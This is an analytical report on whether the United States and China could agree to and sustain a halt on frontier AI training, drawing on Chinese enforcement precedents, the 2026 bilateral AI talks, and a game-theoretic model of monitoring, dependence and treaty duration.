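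On 24 July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects during the nine years of compulsory schooling to become non-profit organisations. The companies could no longer raise money on the stock market, or teach those subjects at weekends and in school holidays. By February 2022, according to the education ministry, the number of in-person centres had fallen from about 124,000 to 9,728. Yu Minhong, the founder of New Oriental, one of the largest companies, wrote in January 2022 that it had dismissed 60,000 people in 2021 and lost about 90 per cent of its market value. The government published no total for the jobs lost, but outside estimates ran into the millions.

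Parents still wanted the lessons, so some teachers began teaching in private homes and charged more, and some families hired them as nannies on paper. From about 2023, as the government grew more worried about weak consumer spending and graduate unemployment, officials enforced the rules less strictly without formally withdrawing the order. New Oriental's revenue in the year to May 2024 was about $4.3 billion, slightly more than in the last year before the order, though by then the company also earned money from non-academic classes and online shopping.

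Bitcoin mining is physically closer to AI, since miners also fill warehouses with specialised chips that run day and night, and look for cheap electricity. On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee announced a crackdown, and several provinces cut off the miners' power within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell from 46 per cent in April to zero in July, then returned to about 22 per cent by September. The centre suspected that miners had been disguising their location, so the true share had probably never reached zero. In October 2025 the industry data service Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14 per cent.

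Some officials had protected the cryptocurrency miners. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had given subsidies and a secure power supply to a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had told his staff to falsify statistics to hide the mining.

Steel and coal are a different case because the state owned much of both industries. In 2016 the labour minister expected 1.8 million workers to lose their jobs as the government closed surplus mines and mills, and the central government set aside 100 billion yuan to resettle them. Officials reported that by 2018 they had met their five-year target of cutting up to 150 million tonnes of steel capacity. Yet recorded steel output rose from about 0.8 billion tonnes in 2016 to more than 1 billion in 2020, as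 the remaining mills produced more. The real rise was smaller, because official figures had left out the output of many of the illegal furnaces that inspectors closed.

The pandemic lockdowns imposed far higher costs than any of these campaigns, until the government abandoned them within weeks at the end of 2022.

Beijing could therefore shut down most of an industry's visible activity in a few months, despite investors' losses. It was much less successful at keeping the activity down for years.

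### Would AI be harder to stop?

Finding the companies would be easier than finding the tutoring centres. Education officials had to deal with 124,000 centres, while only a small number of Chinese companies train models near the frontier. The internet regulator already knows these companies, because they must register generative AI services before offering them to the public. State-owned companies run the power grid and can see which buildings use as much electricity as a large data centre.

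A large training run would also be harder to hide than bitcoin mining. A miner could move a hundred machines into a shed beside a small hydropower station and earn as much per machine as before. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, which is difficult to arrange across many sheds. Better methods of training across distant sites would make hiding easier.

But a halt has far less room for failure, because one hidden cluster could be enough to break it, whereas Beijing could tolerate a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining carrying on in secret. While Xiao Yi ran his city, he hid a mining operation that used a tenth of its power. Local leaders who want to meet an AI target, or who have a half-built data centre in their district, would have similar reasons to ignore a hidden cluster.

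The state is also one of AI's main promoters and customers. The NDRC, MIIT, the state telecom operators and every city with a penetration target back AI, whereas no ministry had staked its reputation on tutoring companies or bitcoin miners. The AI+ plan also directs officials to build very large clusters. Steel is a better comparison, and there the government had to pay for resettling workers and let total output grow. State backing would not make a halt impossible, since Chinese leaders have turned against industries they once promoted, as they did with internet companies in 2020. But the officials enforcing a halt would often be the same people who had been building the clusters.

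A halt would, however, disrupt most companies less than the 2021 campaigns did. The tutoring order ended the main business of the companies it covered, whereas Tencent could keep selling its existing services under a halt.

Sustaining the halt would probably be the hardest part. Officials quietly relaxed the tutoring rules when the economy weakened, and no foreign government had any right to object, but doing the same under a treaty would be a breach. China's growth is already close to the bottom of its target range, so pressure to relax the halt would start early, and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. American negotiators would have good reason to doubt Beijing's will to restrain its companies in the fifth year more than its ability to stop them in the first.

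### What officials say about the dangers of AI

Chinese leaders describe AI as dangerous. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said AI brought risks China had never faced, along with great opportunities. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

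The remedies they propose are tests, rules and international bodies. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It asks governments to assess risks, test AI systems, share information about threats and apply stricter rules to riskier uses. Most of the other points concern computing infrastructure, data, open-source AI and help for poorer countries. None of the plan's 13 points limits how capable models may become or how much compute developers may use.

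Speaking at the same conference a year later, Xi said AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). In the speech's title, he promised a "just and equitable" system of governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

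That language would make some versions of a halt awkward for Beijing. China presents itself as speaking for countries that have little AI, and under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, it would have to explain to those countries why they could not buy chips without signing. Beijing might want the United Nations to approve the treaty, which would take longer.

China's position on military AI is firmer. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and asked countries to use it responsibly (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026). A government that holds this view is unlikely to give up military AI altogether. It could still accept a halt to frontier training, since the PLA's drones and sensors mostly use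 small models.

### Beijing's reply to the calls for a slowdown

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slower frontier development and wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down.

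Two days later a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about these calls and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) reports the exchange in Chinese. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He said that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests. He did not say whether China would slow down.

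The English versions of Guo's answer differ. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times has him condemning "fearmongering", which sounds like a denial that AI is dangerous. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* uses "threat narratives", which is closer to the Chinese. The reporter had just mentioned the supposed threat from China, so Guo was more likely responding to that, though his wording is broad enough to include warnings about AI itself.

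An editorial in the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Relations were already tense because, a few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly.

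Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wanted it while limiting China's access to frontier compute. From Beijing's perspective, Amodei's proposal would have China slow down and remain behind. Beijing's hostility to it is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to a halt that bound both countries equally. They had no such offer to consider, since Trump had said the day before that "whoever wins AI, wins".

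### Scientists and advisers

Several of China's most respected computer scientists have called for stricter limits on AI than their government has. In October 2025, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. In March 2024, Yao had also joined Western scientists in Beijing in proposing red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xue Lan, who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance, also signed the 2024 statement.

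Such prominent people probably wouldn't sign these statements if the leadership found the idea unacceptable. But the government hasn't adopted either position, and it gives up nothing by tolerating a scientist's signature.

When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause on the largest models, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, replied that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. Zhou sells AI products, but many Chinese officials and executives who remember the country's past technological weakness would probably agree with him.

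Foreign policy advisers tend to fall somewhere in between. Tsinghua CISS, an international security research centre, recommends that the two governments start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons, which it calls the most promising area for early cooperation. It puts malfunctions of advanced AI in a separate category. Another CISS paper warns that each country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other. These are sensible places to begin, and they would let frontier development continue. Such advice is closer to what the two governments have discussed than the scientists' statements are.

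### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva dialogue did not continue after the American presidency changed hands.

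China's Foreign Ministry led that dialogue for Beijing, supported by the NDRC, MIIT, the science ministry and the internet regulator. Chinese officials seemed to treat it partly as a way to stabilise relations, as they had treated talks on climate. The White House and the State Department treated it mainly as a matter of national security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The NDRC, which coordinates AI+, would presumably also have a say on a halt.

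Trump and Xi agreed to revive the dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. According to Quartz (2026), officials were still arranging the talks in July, and China preferred technical engagement to political talks. That preference limits what a dialogue can achieve, since only political leaders could agree to a halt.

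US–China contacts increased in early September. Trump's science adviser met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington and focused on a channel for AI incidents.

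Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should develop their own strengths and not guard against each other, and that they should prevent the misuse of AI and keep humans in control of it. His remark about guarding against each other was probably aimed at the chip controls.

The governments then published separate versions of the result, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House version used "super intelligence" throughout, where Beijing's used "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents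 would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. In early October, CCTV's *中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) reported that Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, said he understood the incident channel had begun operating.

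On 10 November Bessent said that, as a next step, Washington wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

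Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that day, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed care. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle the technology, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

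The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. At one point he said humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and at another he said the rule covered only major operations. An army could follow the narrower version and still let software choose individual targets. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

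VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people.

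### What the two governments have not agreed

The presidents have not agreed to halt or slow frontier development, and neither government has formally proposed doing so. The results so far are modest compared with what a halt would require.

| What a halt would need | What the two governments have |
|---|---|
| A limit on training runs or on the capability of models | Nothing |
| A count of AI chips, with inspections | Nothing |
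| A shared way of testing models | An exchange of methods that Bessent expected; neither side appears to have announced one |
| Prompt reports of serious incidents | A channel, with no published definition of an incident |
| Rules for the armed forces | A spoken understanding on human involvement, by Bessent's account |
| A place to negotiate | A dialogue on risks and benefits |

Trump said at a White House press conference that he and Xi would jointly introduce certain safeguards, according to AiF's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек в военных операциях*. He also told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal guardrails, and when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece.

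Xi's call for human control would be easier to turn into a halt than Trump's opposition to global regulation, but it doesn't commit him to one. A government could claim to keep AI under human control by testing each new model before release, while its companies kept training larger ones. Supporters of a halt think that above some capability level no test would be good enough, and Xi has not said whether he agrees.

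A serious offer would force Beijing to decide whether to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres and whether to stop research on better chips just as its own designers were gaining customers. Its public statements avoid both questions. Chinese negotiators would very likely ask for an end to the American chip controls in return. Washington would find this hard to grant because the controls help keep China behind, but an equal limit on training would also remove much of its reason for having them. Bessent has instead said that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, so neither side seems ready to bargain over the controls.

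The two governments do not appear to have held or announced another formal round of the AI dialogue since Shenzhen. The presidents will probably next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

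## How unequal dependence changes when a halt is possible

A halt between Washington and Beijing would last only as long as both preferred it to racing. If AI became more important to one country than to the other, that country would want to leave earlier. A recent economic model can be used to estimate how much one country's rising costs would shorten the halt for both.

### The four outcomes in Gan's model

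In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower six months behind it that agree to stop frontier development for 36 months. He takes many of his starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because in Gan's calibration it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less to learn and must rely more on its own slower research.

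Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover a secret breach and restart before the follower overtakes it. Each government weighs four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Gan's calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0.9 × (1 + half of 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + half of 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
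| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control, roughly the power that goes to whoever is ahead, at another 4. The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is 90 per cent if neither country advances, 80 per cent if one does and 60 per cent if both do. The last number is the cost, which is 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

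All these values are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so he did not try to calibrate them. His results can help show which changes lengthen or shorten a halt, but the dates are not forecasts.

Both countries do better if both stop than if both race. But each does best by cheating while the other stops, so without monitoring both would race and each would get a payoff of 1.0.

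### What it takes for the halt to hold

Monitoring has to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts, both race, and the cheater gets 1.0. If they miss it, the cheater gets 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a breach at a rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window lasts *w* months. The chance of discovery in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). If a country values cheating undetected at 3.2, complying at 2.5 and being caught at 1.0, cheating is no better than complying once *m* × *w* reaches what Gan calls the breakout temptation, ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)], or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.032 findings a month, an average of one every 31 months. Inspectors would then catch a cheater in time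 only 32 per cent of the time, but the expected value of cheating would be 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

Each country will also spend no more on monitoring than it gains from a halt. It spends 27 × *m* and gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

Gan's Proposition 4 combines these two conditions. A halt can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter both countries costs neither of them more than it gains from the halt. In his example, the response window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which he calls the critical window.

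The response window shrinks even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the halt while the models stay as they are, so a country that starts a secret programme later has more chips for it and catches up sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the halt, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The response window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, so the halt can hold only until then. At month 18, a country's payoff from the halt, after monitoring costs, is still 1.04, compared with 1.0 from a race. By month 24 it would be 0.70, so both countries would rather race, even though the leader is no less far ahead than when they signed.

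The result is fragile in several ways. Gan's standard of deterrence is modest. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, a secret advance on the first day would succeed about half the time, and many governments would refuse a treaty on those odds. He also counts a breach as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader, although in his calibration the leader would still be first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. When he replaces his assumed risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which racing brings catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the halt can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so its threat to respond is not believable. Racing also remains a stable outcome throughout, so the model does not show that governments would choose a halt even when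 one is possible.

### What happens when one country's costs rise

Gan gives both countries the same cost of pausing, 0.2, and does not vary it. Dependence on AI progress should raise this cost, because a more dependent country gives up more by stopping. The calculations below use his formulas but are this reference's own extension. Suppose the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3 for one country.

If dependence rises for the follower, its payoff from a halt falls from 2.5 to 2.4 and its gain over racing falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Its temptation to cheat rises to ln(2.2 ÷ 1.4) = 0.452, while the most monitoring it will accept falls to 1.4 ÷ 27 = 0.0519. The critical window is then 0.452 ÷ 0.0519, or about 8.7 months, and the follower's catch-up time reaches that length between months 11 and 12.

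If the burden on the leader rises, the limit on monitoring falls by the same amount, because both countries must agree to bear the burden. But the follower is no more tempted than before. The critical window is about 7.4 months, and the halt can last until about month 17.

| Cost of pausing | Critical window | Halt can hold until about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for both (Gan's example) | 6.9 months | Month 19 |
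| 0.3 for the leader only | 7.4 months | Month 17 |
| 0.3 for the follower only | 8.7 months | Month 11 or 12 |
| 0.3 for both | 8.7 months | Month 11 or 12 |
| Above about 0.44 for either | Over 12 months for that country | Never |

The less willing country determines when the halt ends. The end date is the same whether only the follower has the higher cost or both countries do, so a leader with a low cost cannot prolong the halt alone. An extra cost of 0.1 is about 7 per cent of the follower's gain from a halt, but it shortens the halt by more than a third. If the extra cost is above 0.44, the monitoring needed to deter the follower costs more than the follower would pay, even on the first day.

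Whether the leader's or the follower's dependence does more damage to a halt depends on whether we assume that the leader's secret programme would benefit from the growth in compute. Gan's main example in effect assumes it would not, because it fixes the follower's response window at 12 months. In one variant he lets that window shrink too, and the halt then ends at month 12.4. In that variant, a cost of 0.3 for the leader would end the halt at about month 7, and the same cost for the follower would end it at about month 11. The model therefore doesn't establish whether American or Chinese dependence is the greater threat to a halt, but it does show that either could end it.

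Other kinds of dependence would affect the model differently. Security dependence is better represented as a higher value of strategic control. If that value rises from 4 to 5 for the follower alone, the critical window is about 8.9 months and the halt ends at about month 11. Dependence on AI already in use would matter little if the halt left existing systems alone. But Gan's halt also stops "capability-enhancing adoption", so his cost of pausing includes somewhat more than the cost of halting development.

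There is no statistic for converting a share of GDP or a fall in share prices into these units. The two countries' figures suggest whose cost is higher, but not whether that cost is 0.25 or 0.5.

### Would China's willingness end first?

People who expect China to drop out of a halt first can point to its state-led campaign to spread AI and to military-civil fusion. Friedman gives related political reasons in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a newsletter essay on Plan A. He argues that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, to growth and to a modern army. Its leaders might therefore fully understand the dangers of AI and still choose weaker AI they control over better AI they share with foreigners and let foreigners inspect.

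The economic part of this case is fairly weak, because few large Chinese manufacturers use large models in their operations yet, and officials could meet most of their adoption targets during a halt.

The argument about inspection is much stronger. Friedman thinks the Chinese state is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military-linked work. If so, Beijing might be willing to maintain a halt for longer than it would be willing to prove its compliance.

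In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why the need to prove compliance can prevent a deal. Inspections that catch cheating can also expose secrets that would help the other side attack a country or arm against it more effectively. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even if both would be better off with one. They show that without this conflict, two rivals could always find some level of monitoring that made a deal work.

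They test this on three periods of rivalry, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union later limited mostly weapons they could watch from a distance, and accepted inspections in the few cases where they seemed to reveal little else.

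Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst in closed states and at sites connected to the military or to a government's control of its own population. Both conditions apply to Chinese government computing. Military-civil fusion adds to the difficulty, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give.

Gan's game leaves out this danger because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The danger would act like a higher price for monitoring. If the follower's price were 50% higher, at 40.5, and the cost of pausing stayed at 0.2, the halt would end before month 6. Inspection that Beijing thought dangerous could therefore shorten a halt more than the extra economic dependence in the table above.

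This could change. The US–Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles succeeded only in their second round, once inspection seemed less risky. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can also make rivals more willing to reach an agreement.

### Would the United States' willingness end first?

The case for an American exit rests on the country's lead in AI and its much greater financial exposure to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) considers a forecast that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle could invest up to $9 trillion over five years. He reports that a 10 per cent return on that sum would require about $2.7 trillion of revenue a year, which he considers very ambitious. A sharp fall in technology shares could cause a recession.

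Ferguson is writing about a bubble that might burst without a halt, so some of these losses could come anyway. That weakens the argument a little, because a halt after a crash would cost the United States less than one before it. But if no crash came first, a government that agreed to a halt would be asking millions of shareholders to accept a crash.

American leaders also value being ahead. According to Ferguson, the Trump administration's stated national strategy is "to achieve global AI dominance", and Anthropic argued in May 2026 for policies that would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A halt on equal terms would mean giving up the lead. Friedman adds that even a president who wanted a halt would need private laboratories, Congress and the courts to cooperate, and a formal treaty needs Senate consent.

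Public opinion, by contrast, could make a halt easier to sign. Ferguson cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about how fast AI was developing and 76 per cent wanted it regulated. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. But AI companies and investors are well organised too, and one pro-industry political committee raised more than $125 million in a year. Voters' unease also may not last if their pensions lose value.

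The evidence that the United States depends on AI progress is stronger than the evidence that China does. It is less clear that US dependence would grow. If investment levels off, as some forecasters expect, the cost of stopping could fall again after 2027.

### Relative position

Some writers think dependence matters less than who is ahead. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A counts on a trailing China preferring an enforced tie. Ferguson draws a similar conclusion from history. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limiting its arsenal until it had caught up with the United States, whereas China needs limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack.

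The Soviet case is a problem for this argument. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in the late 1940s, and it responded by building its own bomb. Ferguson answers that the United States showed restraint then and shows much less today. He also fears that, instead of negotiating, Xi may respond to weakness by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. A country that is behind has reason to want limits, but also to act before it falls further behind.

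In Gan's model, how long a halt can last depends on how evenly the two countries share strategic control. He assumes that a halt preserves each country's share, which is half in the main example. If the leader would win 55 per cent in a race and the halt fixes the same split, the halt can last only until month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it can last only until month 2.9. The follower gains less from stopping because the halt locks in its weaker position, so it has more reason to cheat.

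An enforced tie is different, because the follower gets more from the halt than it could expect from the race. In another calculation with Gan's formulas, the leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, but the halt gives each country half. The halt can then last until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. The leader becomes the reluctant side, since its gain falls from 1.62 to 1.26 while the follower's rises from 1.38 to 1.74.

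China's willingness to halt would thus depend heavily on the terms. Plan A's common ceiling would let Chinese companies catch up, whereas an immediate stop would keep the best American models ahead of the best Chinese ones for as long as it lasted. Friedman thinks a fair bargain may not exist, because the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as "technologically enforced containment". Gan's calculation with a tie is somewhat more hopeful, since both countries still gain. But Gan chose the payoffs, and Washington would not gain if it put a much higher value on its lead.

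Catching up would also change when a halt is possible. If the follower got 41 per cent of its progress from the leader, rather than the 81 per cent in the main example, and the rest from its own research, the halt could last only until month 2.5. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and in Gan's example no halt could start. If Beijing, like Moscow, waits for parity before it negotiates, it would do so when each side has the least time to respond to a secret breach.

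### Would sparing existing uses solve the problem?

Unequal dependence matters much less if existing AI stays in use, as it would under both Plan A and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. A pause should then do little harm to a country such as China, which has so far done more to spread the use of AI than to make itself dependent on further progress.

But companies that build for future models would still press for an end to the halt. Allowing existing uses to continue also affects the response window, because data centres built to serve customers hold chips that could run a secret training programme. In Gan's model, growth in this compute shortens the halt, which would end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months. If compute stopped growing, the response window would not shrink.

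China's official plans imply much slower growth in AI computing power than Gan assumes. MIIT wants it to grow about sixfold between 2025 and 2030, doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, the halt could last well beyond month 18.9. A cap on new chips, which the draft treaty allows, would lengthen the halt further.

Letting companies install as many chips as their customers want would limit the economic losses from a halt, but capping the number would give each side more time to respond. A cap would hurt the Chinese chip designers who already have the most to lose, as well as American chip companies. A limit that let the number of chips for everyday use grow slowly would probably be easier to agree on than either extreme.

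### Paying for better monitoring

The cost of monitoring is one of the inputs that affect Gan's date most. Halving it would let the halt hold until month 31.8, after which the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. Doubling it would make a halt impossible from the start. A one-month delay in restarting after cheating is discovered would also make the date earlier, at month 14.8, and a two-month delay would move it to month 10.9.

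Cheaper monitoring could also offset dependence. If the follower's cost of pausing rose to 0.3, cutting the cost of monitoring by about a fifth would return the date to month 18.9.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published by the University of Oxford, also treats verification as decisive, since governments may not be able to reach an agreement they can't verify. But much of what they would need isn't ready. Alexander thought the technology for monitoring data centres was one to two years away. Friedman points out that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule.

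Inspectors could also lengthen the time a cheater needs by keeping most chips out of its reach. Gan assumes the cheating country can use its whole AI programme. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country training in secret on the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The difference between months and a decade comes mostly from how much compute each assumes the cheater has. A reliable count of chips would probably do more for a halt than frequent inspections of what the chips are running.

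None of this removes the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Cheaper cameras and sensors save money, but expense is usually a minor drawback of inspection. To help Beijing, a new method would have to confirm that no forbidden training was under way without revealing who was using the computers.

### Safety research and compensation

Gan proposes that the agreement commit both countries to the same safety research, with verification. In his simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month halt by about a third. When he applies a cut of that size to his game, the halt can hold until month 25.5.

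The same measure would almost cancel the effect of the extra dependence. If the follower loses 0.3 by pausing, matched safety research would move the date from month 11 or 12 to between months 18 and 19. The benefit disappears if verifying the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 per cent. It also depends on both governments believing the risk is serious, because a government that thinks catastrophe unlikely gains little from making it less likely.

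Compensation would address the imbalance more directly. Suppose the follower's cost is 0.3 and the leader's is 0.2. If the leader paid the follower 0.05, each would bear 0.25, and the halt could last until about month 15 instead of month 11 or 12. The payment would have to depend on the follower completing the halt, because otherwise the follower could collect the money while cheating.

The difficulty is choosing what to offer China in return for a halt. Friedman suggests conditional relief from American chip controls, but better chips would strengthen China's own research, leaving the United States less time to respond to a breach. In Gan's example, when the follower's own research roughly doubles and it learns correspondingly less from the leader, the halt ends at month 8.0. Washington could lose more time from this concession than it gained from China's greater willingness to halt. Offering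 access to existing AI services or help with retraining workers would be safer.

If the United States turned out to be the more dependent country, China would have to make concessions to secure a halt. It might accept the first and most thorough inspections, which would make its compliance easier for the United States to verify. This seems more realistic than compensating Nvidia's shareholders.

### Exemptions and planned exits

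Exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles would reduce the burden on particular industries, but inspectors would have to judge what each model is for. An exemption for running and adapting existing models is easier to check, because inspectors need to know only how much training is happening. A military exemption for new models would defeat the purpose of the halt.

A government that expects to become more dependent might accept a halt more easily if it had a fixed end date. In Gan's example, a country that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up, so a one-year halt would end before it could. A second term starting at month 12 could last only about 8.6 months, because compute would have grown by then. Such short terms would keep the leader from being overtaken even if inspectors missed the cheating, although its lead would have shrunk.

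In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys eight treaties or treaty groups and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover withdrawal by individual countries. For a frontier AI agreement, he recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would decide the conditions for raising the limits on training. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

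Finke recognizes that fixed dates have a weakness. Companies that expect the halt to lapse would spend it preparing to develop faster afterwards, and lobbyists would know from the renewal date when to act. If dependence is unequal, most of that pressure would fall on one government. Beijing might resist it more easily than an American administration facing an election, but it too has relaxed strict rules when its economy weakened.

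Open withdrawal would still be much better than secret cheating. In Gan's example, the leader at month 24 would have less than six months to discover a hidden breach and respond. With Finke's notice period, it would learn of the withdrawal four months before the follower restarted and could prepare during that time.
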